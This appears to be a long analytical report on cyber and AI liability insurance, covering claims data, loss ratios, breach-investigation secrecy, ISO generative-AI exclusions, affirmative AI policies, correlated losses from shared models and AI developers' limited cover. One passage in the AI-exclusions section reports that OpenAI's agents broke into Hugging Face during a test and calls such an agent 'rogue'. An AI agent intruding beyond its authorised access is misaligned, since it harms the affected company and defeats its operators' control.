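It also depends on a limited number of expert investigators, whom insurers cannot hold in reserve for a bad year as they do money. Satter (2026), in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, describes the Israeli firm Sygnia reaching its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on 29 October.

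### Did the conditions prevent attacks?

NAIC credits the stricter terms with improving customers' security, but it does not compare those customers with similar firms that faced no such terms. Aon's American clients paid 77% less in ransom on average in 2024 than the year before, which NAIC attributes to better controls and negotiation. But Verizon, whose data are not limited to insured firms, also found that more victims were refusing to pay, with the share reaching 64% in its 2025 report. So some of the improvement would probably have happened without insurers.

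Claims records are a good source on how attackers get in. Lion Specialty's insurance newsletter *A third of D&O premium gone in four years* reports that 87% of ransomware claims in 2025 began with remote access, so insurers have good reason to ask about remote logins.

The same records are much less helpful for judging whether a precaution works. The newsletter also reports that 60% of one criminal group's victims had leading endpoint protection installed. Whether that counts against the software depends on how many of the firms the group might have attacked had it. If 80% did, firms with the software suffered attacks at less than half the rate of the others, but if only 40% did, the rate was more than twice as high. Without that percentage, an insurer cannot tell whether to require the software or ignore it.

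Even if the percentage were known, selection would make it hard to interpret. A company that adopts multi-factor login early probably also updates its software and trains its staff, so its good record may have little to do with the login. Insurers also turn away some of the worst applicants, which makes insured firms look safer than uninsured ones even if insurance changes nobody's behaviour. Selection can also have the opposite effect, because firms that know they are likely targets have more reason to buy cover.

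The cost of claims is also a poor measure of security. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in Chubb's claims data, the average cost was stable among small firms but rose steeply among large ones. Chubb attributes the rise partly to the growing cost of lost business and privacy lawsuits. So a company could improve its security and still have a more expensive claim than it would have had five years earlier.

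A convincing test would look more like the comparison of fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois. For example, an insurer could require multi-factor login from customers who renew in January, and from everyone else only in July. Comparing attacks on the two groups during those months would fairly measure the requirement's effect. None of the figures above comes from a test like this. Most come from insurers, brokers and security companies, which profit if customers believe in the precautions they recommend.

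Insurers' requirements very probably sped up the spread of multi-factor login, since a firm that needed cover had to comply. It is much harder to determine how many attacks this prevented, and claims records alone are not enough to do so.

### Right in total, wrong for each buyer

Schwarcz and Wolff's main complaint is that most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry because they find it so hard to judge a customer's security. A company that spends heavily on security therefore pays about the same as a careless competitor of the same size.

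Such a market can still look healthy. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms with the same revenue in the same industry. Half are careful, with a 1% chance each year of a $1 million claim, and half are careless, with a 5% chance. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges every firm $60,000.

| | Careful firm | Careless firm | All 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $10,000 | $50,000 | $30 million |
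| Premium if all pay the same | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60 million |
| Resulting loss ratio | 17% | 83% | 50% |
| Premium if each pays for its own risk | $20,000 | $100,000 | $60 million |
| Resulting loss ratio | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The published loss ratios provide only the last column, so nobody can use them to tell which of the two ways of pricing an insurer used. In both cases the insurer collects $60 million, pays out half of it and earns a normal return.

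In the chemical plant example, a careless firm that became careful by spending $20,000 a year would save $80,000 in premiums if insurers charged each firm for its own risk, but nothing if they charged every firm the same.

Inaccurate prices for individual firms can eventually make an insurer's total premiums inaccurate too, through adverse selection. If half of the careful firms decided that $60,000 was too much and left, the insurer would have $45 million of premiums and $27.5 million of expected claims, and its loss ratio would rise to 61%. AM Best says that for several years large companies with sophisticated cyber defences have been moving some or all of their cyber risk to their own captive insurers. This may be adverse selection, though the companies may also have other reasons. NAIC's figures leave out these captives, so the public record becomes less complete as they grow.

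A little evidence suggests that prices are uneven relative to risk even across firms of different sizes, although insurers can easily observe size. Aon found that the smallest firms had historically produced lower loss ratios than others. This alone does not prove that small firms overpay, because the cost of selling a policy does not fall with the customer's size, so small policies need higher premiums relative to claims. A better check would be to group customers of the same size and industry by how well they protect themselves and compare the groups' loss ratios.

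Trout accepts most of this. He agrees that an insurer whose premiums ignore precautions loses an important way to encourage them, and that a good overall loss ratio does not prove that each customer's price is right. But he argues that crude prices still restrain how much risk firms take. A company that doubles its revenue pays roughly twice the premium, so it has to count some of the expected cost of attacks when deciding whether to expand.

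That is true, but the restraint is poorly targeted. In the example, if a careful firm doubled in size, its expected claims would rise by $10,000 and its premium by $60,000. A careless firm's premium would rise by the same amount, even though its expected claims would rise by $50,000. Revenue is also a loose measure of exposure, since a shop that starts storing its customers' medical details becomes a much more tempting target even if its sales stay the same. And the average cyber premium is $2,287, so few firms would change their plans because of it.

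Conditions are a better answer to Schwarcz and Wolff. If the insurer in the example refused to cover any firm that had not taken the $20,000 precaution, it could charge everyone $20,000 and keep its 50% loss ratio. The careless firms would then pay $40,000 for insurance and security instead of $60,000 for insurance alone. The insurer would not need to grade its customers finely, but it would have to know that the precaution worked and be able to check that firms had taken it.

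Trout is also right that insurers have priced cyber cover fairly well for ordinary years. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. It cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion but did not cause a substantial rise in premiums.

The record is less reassuring about individual insurers and about disasters. Starr's cyber loss ratio was 0% in 2023 and 96% in 2024, so one year's result is weak evidence of an insurer's skill. In 2023 the insurer Coalition estimated that a once-in-250-years American cyber disaster would cost insurers $30 billion, about three times that year's premiums. No event of that size has yet tested cyber insurance prices, and insurers have kept their total losses under control partly by excluding or limiting the largest ones, including those from war.

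### Why breach findings stay secret

The lawyers who direct the investigation of a cyber attack may prevent the insurer from finding out how it happened, whereas an insurer can send someone to find out how a fire started.

Insurers began bringing in lawyers at the start of a claim because thefts of personal data led to expensive lawsuits. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people about such thefts, and many of those people sued. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute put the average legal costs of a breach at $1.07 million, more than the $990,000 spent on detecting and investigating it. Insurers kept bringing in lawyers at the start for ransomware attacks, although lawsuits were less common in those cases.

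The lawyers' main advantage is secrecy. People who sue a company may be able to demand a report by investigators the company hired itself, but if a lawyer hires the investigators to help give legal advice, American law usually keeps their communications confidential. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others about the effects of this arrangement.

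They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted their contact with the company's staff, and let few people there see the conclusions. Some lawyers preferred investigators who did not already know the company's network. Law firms increasingly asked for no final report. One investigator recalled explaining a breach to a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and knew nothing about the security standards for payment cards.

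Lawyers also frequently refused to give insurers any written account of the breach, because sharing it might end its legal protection. The insurer still learns what the attack cost, but may not learn which precautions the company had in place or why they failed. Secrecy can save the insurer money on one claim by making a lawsuit against the company harder to win, but it leaves all insurers knowing less about which precautions to require from future customers.

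Secrecy therefore limits the value of the separate records that cyber insurers now keep, because reinsurers cannot combine findings that nobody wrote down. NAIC says that reinsurers, which take on more than half of the world's cyber premiums, combine data from many insurers to improve the terms of cover.

Trout agrees that secrecy hampers learning and thinks only new laws can fix this. Schwarcz and colleagues propose making investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer directs them, and requiring victims to disclose specific technical evidence in return. A company could then ask its investigators for frank advice without having to give it to people who might sue, and insurers could learn how the attack succeeded.

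In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to report serious incidents to the government. State insurance regulators expanded their reporting form for 2024, but the new version mainly separates types of policy and shows premiums by state, and insurers do not have to report how the attackers got in.

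## AI exclusions since 2024: what insurers have withdrawn and what they still sell

Insurers were already selling separate cyber policies when they excluded computer attacks from ordinary ones. Policies that replace the excluded AI cover are much newer, and most have been on sale for less than two years.

Even so, many businesses still have silent cover for AI in December 2026, and a few insurers sell affirmative cover with limits of up to $50 million. American insurers have obtained permission to exclude generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, from standard business policies. It is unclear how often they use that permission, because nobody has published a count of policies with such an exclusion.

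*"A-Eye" on Coverage*, by the law firm Jones Day, lists ordinary policies that may pay for AI losses when no exclusion applies. A general liability policy may cover a crash involving a self-driving car, and a policy for employment disputes may cover discrimination by a hiring program. If a logistics program fails and halts deliveries, a cyber or property policy may pay for the lost business.

Insurers have probably charged nothing for most of this cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research organisation CSIS, cites the reinsurance broker Lockton Re's finding that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Like the pollution and cyber exclusions, an AI exclusion therefore removes protection but no price signal.

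### The three standard forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) wrote three optional exclusions that insurers have been able to add to its standard policies since January 2026.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
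| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" is a group of wrongs that includes libel, some invasions of privacy and copyright infringement in advertisements.

The forms all define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code. The insurance agents' association known as the Big "I" reproduces the definition in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. (Verisk is ISO's parent company.) ChatGPT plainly meets this definition, but a shop's chatbot that only offers answers written by staff does not, because it wasn't trained on data. A program that scores loan applicants is harder to classify, since an insurer could argue that a score is a "response".

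The words "arising out of" may matter more than the definition, because they could exclude a claim even when AI did a tiny part of the work. For example, if a builder uses AI only to estimate the load on one beam and that beam fails, the exclusion could apply. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports this reading from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. The broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that a gap in cover can also put a builder in breach of a contract or weaken its bid for public work.

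Courts may read AI exclusions narrowly, as they did the war exclusion in Merck's policies. According to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a law firm's post for buyers of insurance, some judges have required insurers to pay when the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. Judges have also refused to apply an exclusion so broadly that it would "swallow" the cover the buyer paid for. If nearly everything a company does soon involves some AI tool, a broad reading would leave the company with very little insurance.

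That last argument is weaker against the ISO forms than it sounds. A shop with CG 40 47 in its policy is still covered when a customer slips on a wet floor, even if the shop uses AI to write its advertisements. The argument applies better to a company whose only product is a chatbot.

### Berkley's exclusion and the quieter limits

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further than ISO. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes Berkley's wording as the first "absolute" AI exclusion. Berkley wrote it for three kinds of policy, which cover directors accused of mismanagement, professionals accused of mistakes, and people accused of mishandling pension or benefit plans (fiduciary liability).

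Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". It also covers a company's statements about AI, its breaches of AI law, and its failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated. Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition would probably cover a bank's fraud filter, and Policyholder Pulse points out that it could include tools that companies have used for years.

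CSIS worries about the word "alleged", since it lets an insurer refuse to pay when a plaintiff merely claims that AI was involved. But plaintiffs usually want the insurer to pay, because it has the money, so their lawyers have good reason to leave AI out of the complaint where they can. In *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, the law firm Fenwick points out that cover often depends more on how a claim is worded than on the technology behind it. The same hiring program could lead to a discrimination claim under one policy or a software claim under another.

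Berkley's exclusion may lead to disputes sooner than the ISO forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that most AI lawsuits so far concern intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and misleading statements to investors. Few of those involve the bodily injury or property damage that a general liability policy mainly covers. McMullin expects the first disputes over AI exclusions to arise under directors' and professional liability policies.

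Other insurers still cover AI but set a sub-limit for it, as cyber insurers did for ransomware. CSIS reports such sub-limits in cyber and professional policies. Fenwick describes changes that a buyer would miss by searching the policy for an AI exclusion, such as a narrower definition or a new question on the application form.

Cyber policies remain the most dependable ordinary cover for AI losses, according to Fenwick. Some insurers have added wording to confirm that they pay for AI-driven attacks and deepfake fraud. Cover is less certain for attacks by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Security officers who reviewed the incident advised companies to check how their policies define "user", since a definition limited to employees and contractors might leave out a rogue agent.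 ISO had confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents as well, eleven days before OpenAI admitted its part in the incident.

### Filed, attached or enforced

A licensed American insurer generally has to file a new exclusion with a state's regulator before using it there. Trades Coverage searched these filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one.

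Those figures count permissions to use an exclusion. The headline of Rosanes' *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) describes them as policies, but the article's evidence is the same 2,369 records. (CGL stands for commercial general liability.) An insurer that files one form in 40 states creates 40 records, and each record could lead to many policies with the exclusion or to none.

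| Stage | What is known |
|---|---|
| Insurers file an exclusion | 4,078 state records by 31 July 2026 |
| The exclusion comes into force, so insurers may use it | 2,369 of those records |
| Insurers attach it to policies | Individual examples, but no published count |
| Insurers refuse claims because of it | No published count |
| A court interprets it | No reported ruling |

*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, another Big "I" article, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". An insurer may file early to start the approval process and then use the form only for risky customers. AIG has filed an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management he did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

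Predictions of rapid adoption are common. A founder of Testudo said that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells AI insurance and would benefit if they did. The law firm Cohen Seglias, in *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, expects quick adoption because ISO wording underlies about 82% of American property and casualty policies. The exclusions could therefore spread widely, but competition may slow them, since customers who object can look for an insurer that doesn't use them.

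Regulators have done little to stop insurers from excluding AI. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, the news site The Information found that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI. Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings, put the approval rate for early 2026 at only about 41%, but found that regulators had rejected fewer than 1%. The rest were presumably still pending or had taken effect without a formal decision. When regulators rejected an exclusion, they usually objected that it was too broad, lacked a proper definition of generative AI or conflicted with a state's AI laws.

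About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a company's ordinary liability policy has reached its limit. A company with a $1 million general liability policy and a $10 million umbrella policy could therefore be covered for only the first $1 million of an AI loss. Seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings.

The filings also leave out part of the market, because surplus lines insurers (specialists that operate outside the state licensing system) don't have to file their forms. Some of them excluded AI before ISO did. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion from a policy that removes cover for any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. In one respect this is narrower than CG 40 47, since it applies only to the policyholder's use, whereas the ISO definition doesn't distinguish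 between a company's own AI and a supplier's.

No court appears to have ruled on any of these exclusions. McMullin said in the summer of 2026 that there had been no bellwether case, and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the disputes as "coming". A court can rule only after somebody has suffered harm and sued, and the insurer has refused to pay, so the lack of rulings doesn't show that insurers have left the forms unused. By the end of 2026, nearly every one-year policy will have come up for renewal since the ISO forms took effect.

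John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. CSIS says exclusions will slow the adoption of AI because many businesses are effectively forbidden from doing anything they can't insure. Builders show little sign of slowing yet. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders, 38% of contractors reported a measurable effect of AI on their business, up from 17% the year before, though many may not know whether their policies exclude it.

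### One injury, with and without the exclusion

Suppose a customer asks a swimming pool shop's generative AI chatbot how to clear cloudy water, and it recommends mixing two of the shop's chemicals. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which damages the customer's lungs. The customer wins $600,000 in compensation, and the shop's legal costs come to $150,000. The shop's general liability policy pays up to $1 million for an accident, plus legal costs. The table leaves out deductibles.

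| The shop's insurance | Insurers pay | The shop pays |
|---|---|---|
| General liability policy, no AI exclusion | $750,000 | Nothing |
| The same policy with CG 40 48 | $750,000 | Nothing |
| The same policy with CG 40 47 | Nothing | $750,000 |
| With CG 40 47, if the customer also blames the label on the bottle but the court blames only the chatbot | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| With CG 40 47, plus an AI policy that covers bodily injury | $750,000 | Nothing |

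CG 40 48 makes no difference because it removes only coverage for personal and advertising injury. In the fourth row, the insurer pays the legal costs because it must generally defend the whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. If the court had based liability only on the label, the insurer would have paid the compensation too.

The shop's other policies would probably not help, because nobody broke into its computers, and cyber and professional policies commonly exclude bodily injury. The shop could try to recover the money from the model's supplier, but AI suppliers cap their liability in their standard contracts. OpenAI's business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to CSIS. If the shop paid $2,400 in that time, it could recover at most $2,400 from OpenAI.

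The date of the injury also matters, as it did for pollution. If the customer breathed the gas in December 2025 and the insurer added CG 40 47 in January 2026, the 2025 policy would pay, even if the customer sued in 2028. Policyholder Pulse suggests that buyers can also use the new exclusion as evidence that earlier policies covered AI, because the insurer would presumably not have needed to add it otherwise.

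Without the exclusion, the shop had little financial reason to test its chatbot, since its premium did not depend on what the chatbot told people. Suppose the chance of such an accident is 1% a year and testing would reduce it to 0.2%. Once the exclusion applies, testing saves the shop an average of $6,000 a year, if the shop could pay $750,000 and knows it has lost its cover. A small shop may not have the money or know about the exclusion. If it has only $200,000, the injured customer is left at least $400,000 short. Trades Coverage notes that large construction companies have risk managers who watch for new exclusions, while small ones rely on their brokers.

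### Policies that cover AI by name

Several firms sell affirmative cover for AI. Many of them are managing general agents, which design, price and sell policies on behalf of the insurers that pay the claims.

| Seller and date | What the policy covers | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, 2018 | AI that performs worse than its seller guaranteed | Munich Re, with some policies shared through the insurer Mosaic |
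| AXA XL, October 2024 | Corrupted training data, misuse of others' material and breaches of the EU's AI Act, as an addition to a cyber policy | AXA XL |
| Armilla, April 2025 | False output ("hallucination"), other errors, poor performance and breaches of regulation | Chaucer and Axis Capital |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), July 2025 | AI agents' false output, copyright infringement and data leaks | Insurers in or backed by the Lloyd's market |
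| Testudo, January 2026 | Claims over generative AI, including bodily injury and property damage | Insurers backed by Lloyd's |

Other products are narrower. Coalition pays for the response to a deepfake, but a company that wires money to an impostor may need a separate crime policy to recover the money. The Lloyd's syndicate Apollo ibott covers autonomous systems and takes part in an insurance programme for Uber's self-driving vehicles. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026, and in June the insurer CFC wrote AI cover into seven of its existing products.

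Unlike liability insurance, Munich Re's cover backs a software seller's guarantee of how well its AI will perform. Suppose a company guarantees a lender that its program will misread no more than 3% of the pay slips in mortgage applications. The lender runs 100,000 pay slips through the program, which misreads 5,000, which is 2,000 more than the guarantee allows. If the guarantee pays $50 for each extra mistake, the company owes the lender $100,000, and Munich Re pays that sum.

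Munich Re settles claims based on the error rate, so nobody has to sue or prove carelessness. It can test the program before setting a price. The premium rises with the volume of work, each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reports can show a fall in accuracy. These features make AI performance fairly easy to insure, but a performance guarantee would not compensate the customer with damaged lungs.

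Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million. PYMNTS gives a range of $2 million to $50 million for separate AI liability policies, with premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Those ranges combine small and large buyers, so readers cannot tell from them what $1 million of cover costs. They also cannot tell how much a safer system would reduce the premium.

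Sellers differ in how closely they examine customers. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening program before insuring it. Beazley asks structured questions about how a company governs its AI. Testudo said before its launch that it would not require invasive, time-consuming audits. That makes its policy easier to buy, but Testudo learns less about whether a customer tests its chatbot. Cyber insurers that relied on application forms had the same problem.

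The cover a company can buy also depends on whether it built the AI. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Testudo covers companies that use a supplier's AI, but it planned at first to turn away developers and suppliers, including those that adapt another company's model into a product. Trades Coverage found no policy from a state-licensed insurer that replaces the cover contractors lose under the exclusions, so contractors would have to look among surplus lines insurers.

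Demand for AI cover seems strong. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90% wanted cover for AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Nobody outside the insurers can yet see whether that would be enough to cover the claims. Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues examined the market, and Munich Re doesn't publish the losses on its performance cover.

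### A map of what insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues listed 55 ways in which AI can cause a loss, from false output to deepfake fraud. They compared each with 26 insurance products and exclusions: 14 products that cover AI by name, six ordinary types of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations from public material such as insurers' web pages, regulatory filings and press reports. They settled disagreements by discussion and usually chose the more cautious answer if doubt remained.

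| Judgement | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| The product covers the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent: the policy neither promises nor excludes cover | 127 | 27.5% |
| The product excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not relevant, or no public position | 969 | |

The study helps show where insurers want business. Insurers claim to cover copyright infringement in nine products and false output in eight. None claims to cover "shadow AI", where employees use AI tools without permission.

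The 52.7% figure is a poor guide to how much AI risk is insured. Leung and colleagues counted hallucination, for example, as covered if an insurer's web page listed it, whatever the terms of the contract, so they call their figure an upper limit. They also gave each product equal weight, so a start-up's policy with a few dozen customers counts as much as a form that could apply to most American businesses. The threats also overlap, since several are ways to slip harmful instructions into an AI system.

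The study counted only three of the 55 threats as excluded by the ISO forms, because only those three clearly matched the published wording. It counted 39 as excluded by Berkley's absolute exclusion. If courts read "arising out of" broadly enough for the ISO forms to exclude 39 as well, the table's total would rise from 91 exclusions to 127.

A chart in the Geneva Association's 2025 report compares 14 AI risks with eight ordinary types of corporate insurance, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Much of that count reflects how insurers divide risks among policies, though CSIS treats the chart as showing insurers' retreat. For example, a policy for employment disputes has never paid for patent infringement, with or without AI. A company needs only one policy that covers each loss, so most of the combinations could be excluded even if every risk were covered by some policy.

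Neither chart measures claims. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues matched their 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent threat, but only three products clearly covered it. Seven covered model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes), which had no recorded incidents. Drift may still be common, because a program that slowly gets worse seldom makes the news. But insurers appear to have chosen risks they can measure and limit by contract, which are not necessarily the ones that hurt people most often.

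### Many customers, one model

The Geneva Association also tested generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for an insurable risk and found that it failed three outright and comfortably met only one. Two of the failed criteria concern the maximum possible loss and what the buyer knows that the insurer does not. CSIS describes the third inconsistently, as the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another.

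CSIS illustrates how widely AI losses vary by comparing the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada with the $1.5 billion that the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright case. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty of setting a price, because an insurer would not average those two losses. It could cover customer service chatbots and copyright claims against AI developers under separate policies, each with its own limit.

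The maximum loss is a more serious problem. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Ordinary professional mistakes rarely cause so many losses.

Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 accountancy firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of making a mistake that costs a client $1 million. The insurer expects 20 claims a year, and in more than 95% of years there will be between 11 and 29. If each firm pays $15,000 a year, the insurer collects $30 million, enough to pay 29 claims. The insurer also has decades of records to check its estimate against.

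Now suppose that 1,000 of the firms use the same AI model to check tax returns. In one year out of 200, an update causes the model to miss the same error for all of them. This adds only $5,000 a year to each firm's expected loss, which the insurer could easily include in the premium. But in the bad year, the insurer faces an extra 1,000 claims, or $1 billion, which is more than 33 years of premiums at the old price.

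The insurer could cap its payment to each firm at $50,000 for a fault in a shared model. The bad year would then cost an extra $50 million, which an insurer with some capital in reserve could survive. Each firm would have to cover the remaining $950,000 itself. Leung and colleagues expect such sub-limits, or exclusions for failures at an AI provider, to appear before any larger solution. None of the products they studied was designed to handle claims that accumulate across many policyholders.

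Insurers have no record from which to estimate how likely such a year is, because no failure of this kind has yet produced a large wave of claims. Companies adapt the same model to different tasks, and many have people check its work, so one fault may not harm them all. A fault that affects questions about tax, for example, would not affect a company that uses the model to write advertisements. But a provider can change a model for all its customers at once, and one security flaw could expose every company that depends on it.

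Companies may rely on a few AI models for hiring, medical advice and legal work, so one fault could lead to claims under many types of policy. This risk differs in degree from cyber risk. NotPetya and CrowdStrike's faulty update both reached many companies through shared software, and insurers have kept selling cyber cover. CSIS regards the dependence on shared models as new, because a cyber attack on one company does not automatically reach every other company with the same software.

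A single customer can also produce thousands of claims. Lyons gives the example of a factory whose AI camera passes a whole run of defective goods before anybody notices. The limits on the factory's own policy would cap what its insurer pays, although a court might have to decide whether there was one accident or thousands. The ISO exclusions might not apply, since a camera that sorts good parts from bad doesn't obviously "create content".

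An insurer can't tell how many claims one fault could bring unless it knows which AI models its customers use. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market and concluded that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI and often could not tell whether a customer used it. An easy first step would be to ask for the model's name on the application form. Some customers would be unable to answer, because they buy software from a supplier that has built another company's model into it.

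## AI developers that cannot buy enough cover: effects on safety and on knowledge of the risk

The few companies that build the AI models many insured businesses share cannot buy nearly enough insurance for themselves. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Carrier Management (2025). One of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower, and all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in its current lawsuits.

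Anthropic, which makes Claude, had to disclose its risks publicly before it could sell shares. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, it warned that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

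Such warnings are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, because lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits. Anthropic's list ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

A settlement that Anthropic has already begun to pay is better evidence that its insurance cover is too small. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over copyright. EconoFact calls this the largest copyright settlement in history. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company paid the first $450 million on 19 August 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

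Nobody has a well-founded estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost, so the table includes two other kinds of disaster for scale. One is a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological terrorist attack. Anthropic warns in its filing that its best models could help people who want dangerous weapons.

| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks, 2025 | Up to $300 million |
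| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Most cover that any one company can buy, by Trout's estimate | $20 billion |
| Damage from the Fukushima nuclear accident | More than $200 billion |
| Modellers' largest estimate for a terrorist attack | $625 billion |
| Surplus capital of American property and casualty insurers, 2023 | $1.1 trillion |

Insurers have the money to sell an AI developer more than $300 million of cover. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, notes that airlines and nuclear operators hold single policies in the low billions. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said insurers could bear a single AI loss of $400 million, according to The Decoder. The obstacle is correlated loss. If an OpenAI model fails, an insurer may have to pay both OpenAI and many of its customers for the same fault, so any cover it sells OpenAI adds to a loss it may already face.

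Developers also hold ordinary policies for professional mistakes, injuries and cyber attacks, partly because large customers insist on them. In 2025 brokers generally expected these policies to cover most AI accidents seen so far. But Trout says they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are the forms an AI catastrophe seems most likely to take.

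OpenAI and Anthropic have considered using investors' money to pay claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. CSIS reports that both have explored doing this through a captive insurer. If OpenAI put $5 billion into a captive, victims could be surer of getting that money, but OpenAI would have no more money than before, and no outside insurer would have examined how it tests its models.

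### The motive to prevent small and large disasters

A developer without insurance pays for the harm it is liable for until its money runs out. A developer that can afford the loss has the full motive to prevent it, like the solvent owner of the chemical plant. More insurance would not have strengthened Anthropic's reason to avoid its $1.5 billion settlement, and might have weakened it.

For larger harms, the owners' losses no longer match the victims' losses. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026, after raising $122 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Suppose a very large disaster drives away OpenAI's customers and panics its investors, so that the company can pay victims only $100 billion before it fails. Suppose also that a precaution would cut the yearly chance of the disaster by one in a thousand.

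| Harm to others | OpenAI's owners lose | Victims receive | Yearly value of the precaution to the owners | Average harm it prevents each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| $200 billion | $852 billion | $100 billion | $852 million | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | $852 billion | $100 billion | $852 million | $1 billion |
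| $10 trillion | $852 billion | $100 billion | $852 million | $10 billion |

As the potential harm grows, a developer becomes unable to compensate victims fully long before its owners' incentive to prevent the disaster becomes too weak. After a $200 billion disaster, victims would receive half of what they lost, but the owners would have had more than enough reason to prevent it because they would lose the whole company. Their incentive becomes too weak only when the harm exceeds the company's value. For a $10 trillion disaster, they would spend at most $852 million a year on a precaution worth up to $10 billion a year.

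Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on 4 December 2026, so its owners' financial motive to prevent a disaster should grow with the harm up to roughly that sum. But if a developer is worth $6 billion, as the French company Mistral was in 2025, the precaution against a $200 billion disaster is worth only $6 million a year to its owners, or 3% of the harm prevented.

These company values are a poor guide to what victims could collect. A market value is the price of the last few shares sold multiplied by the total number of shares, and nobody could sell them all at that price, least of all after a disaster. Anthropic's value has swung widely even without a disaster. It ended its first day of trading on 19 November at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Two Fortune articles, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* and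 *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, report that the shares fell below their offer price within a week and then rose to about 45% above it. The company's value therefore fell below $1.5 trillion and rose to $2.2 trillion in about two weeks.

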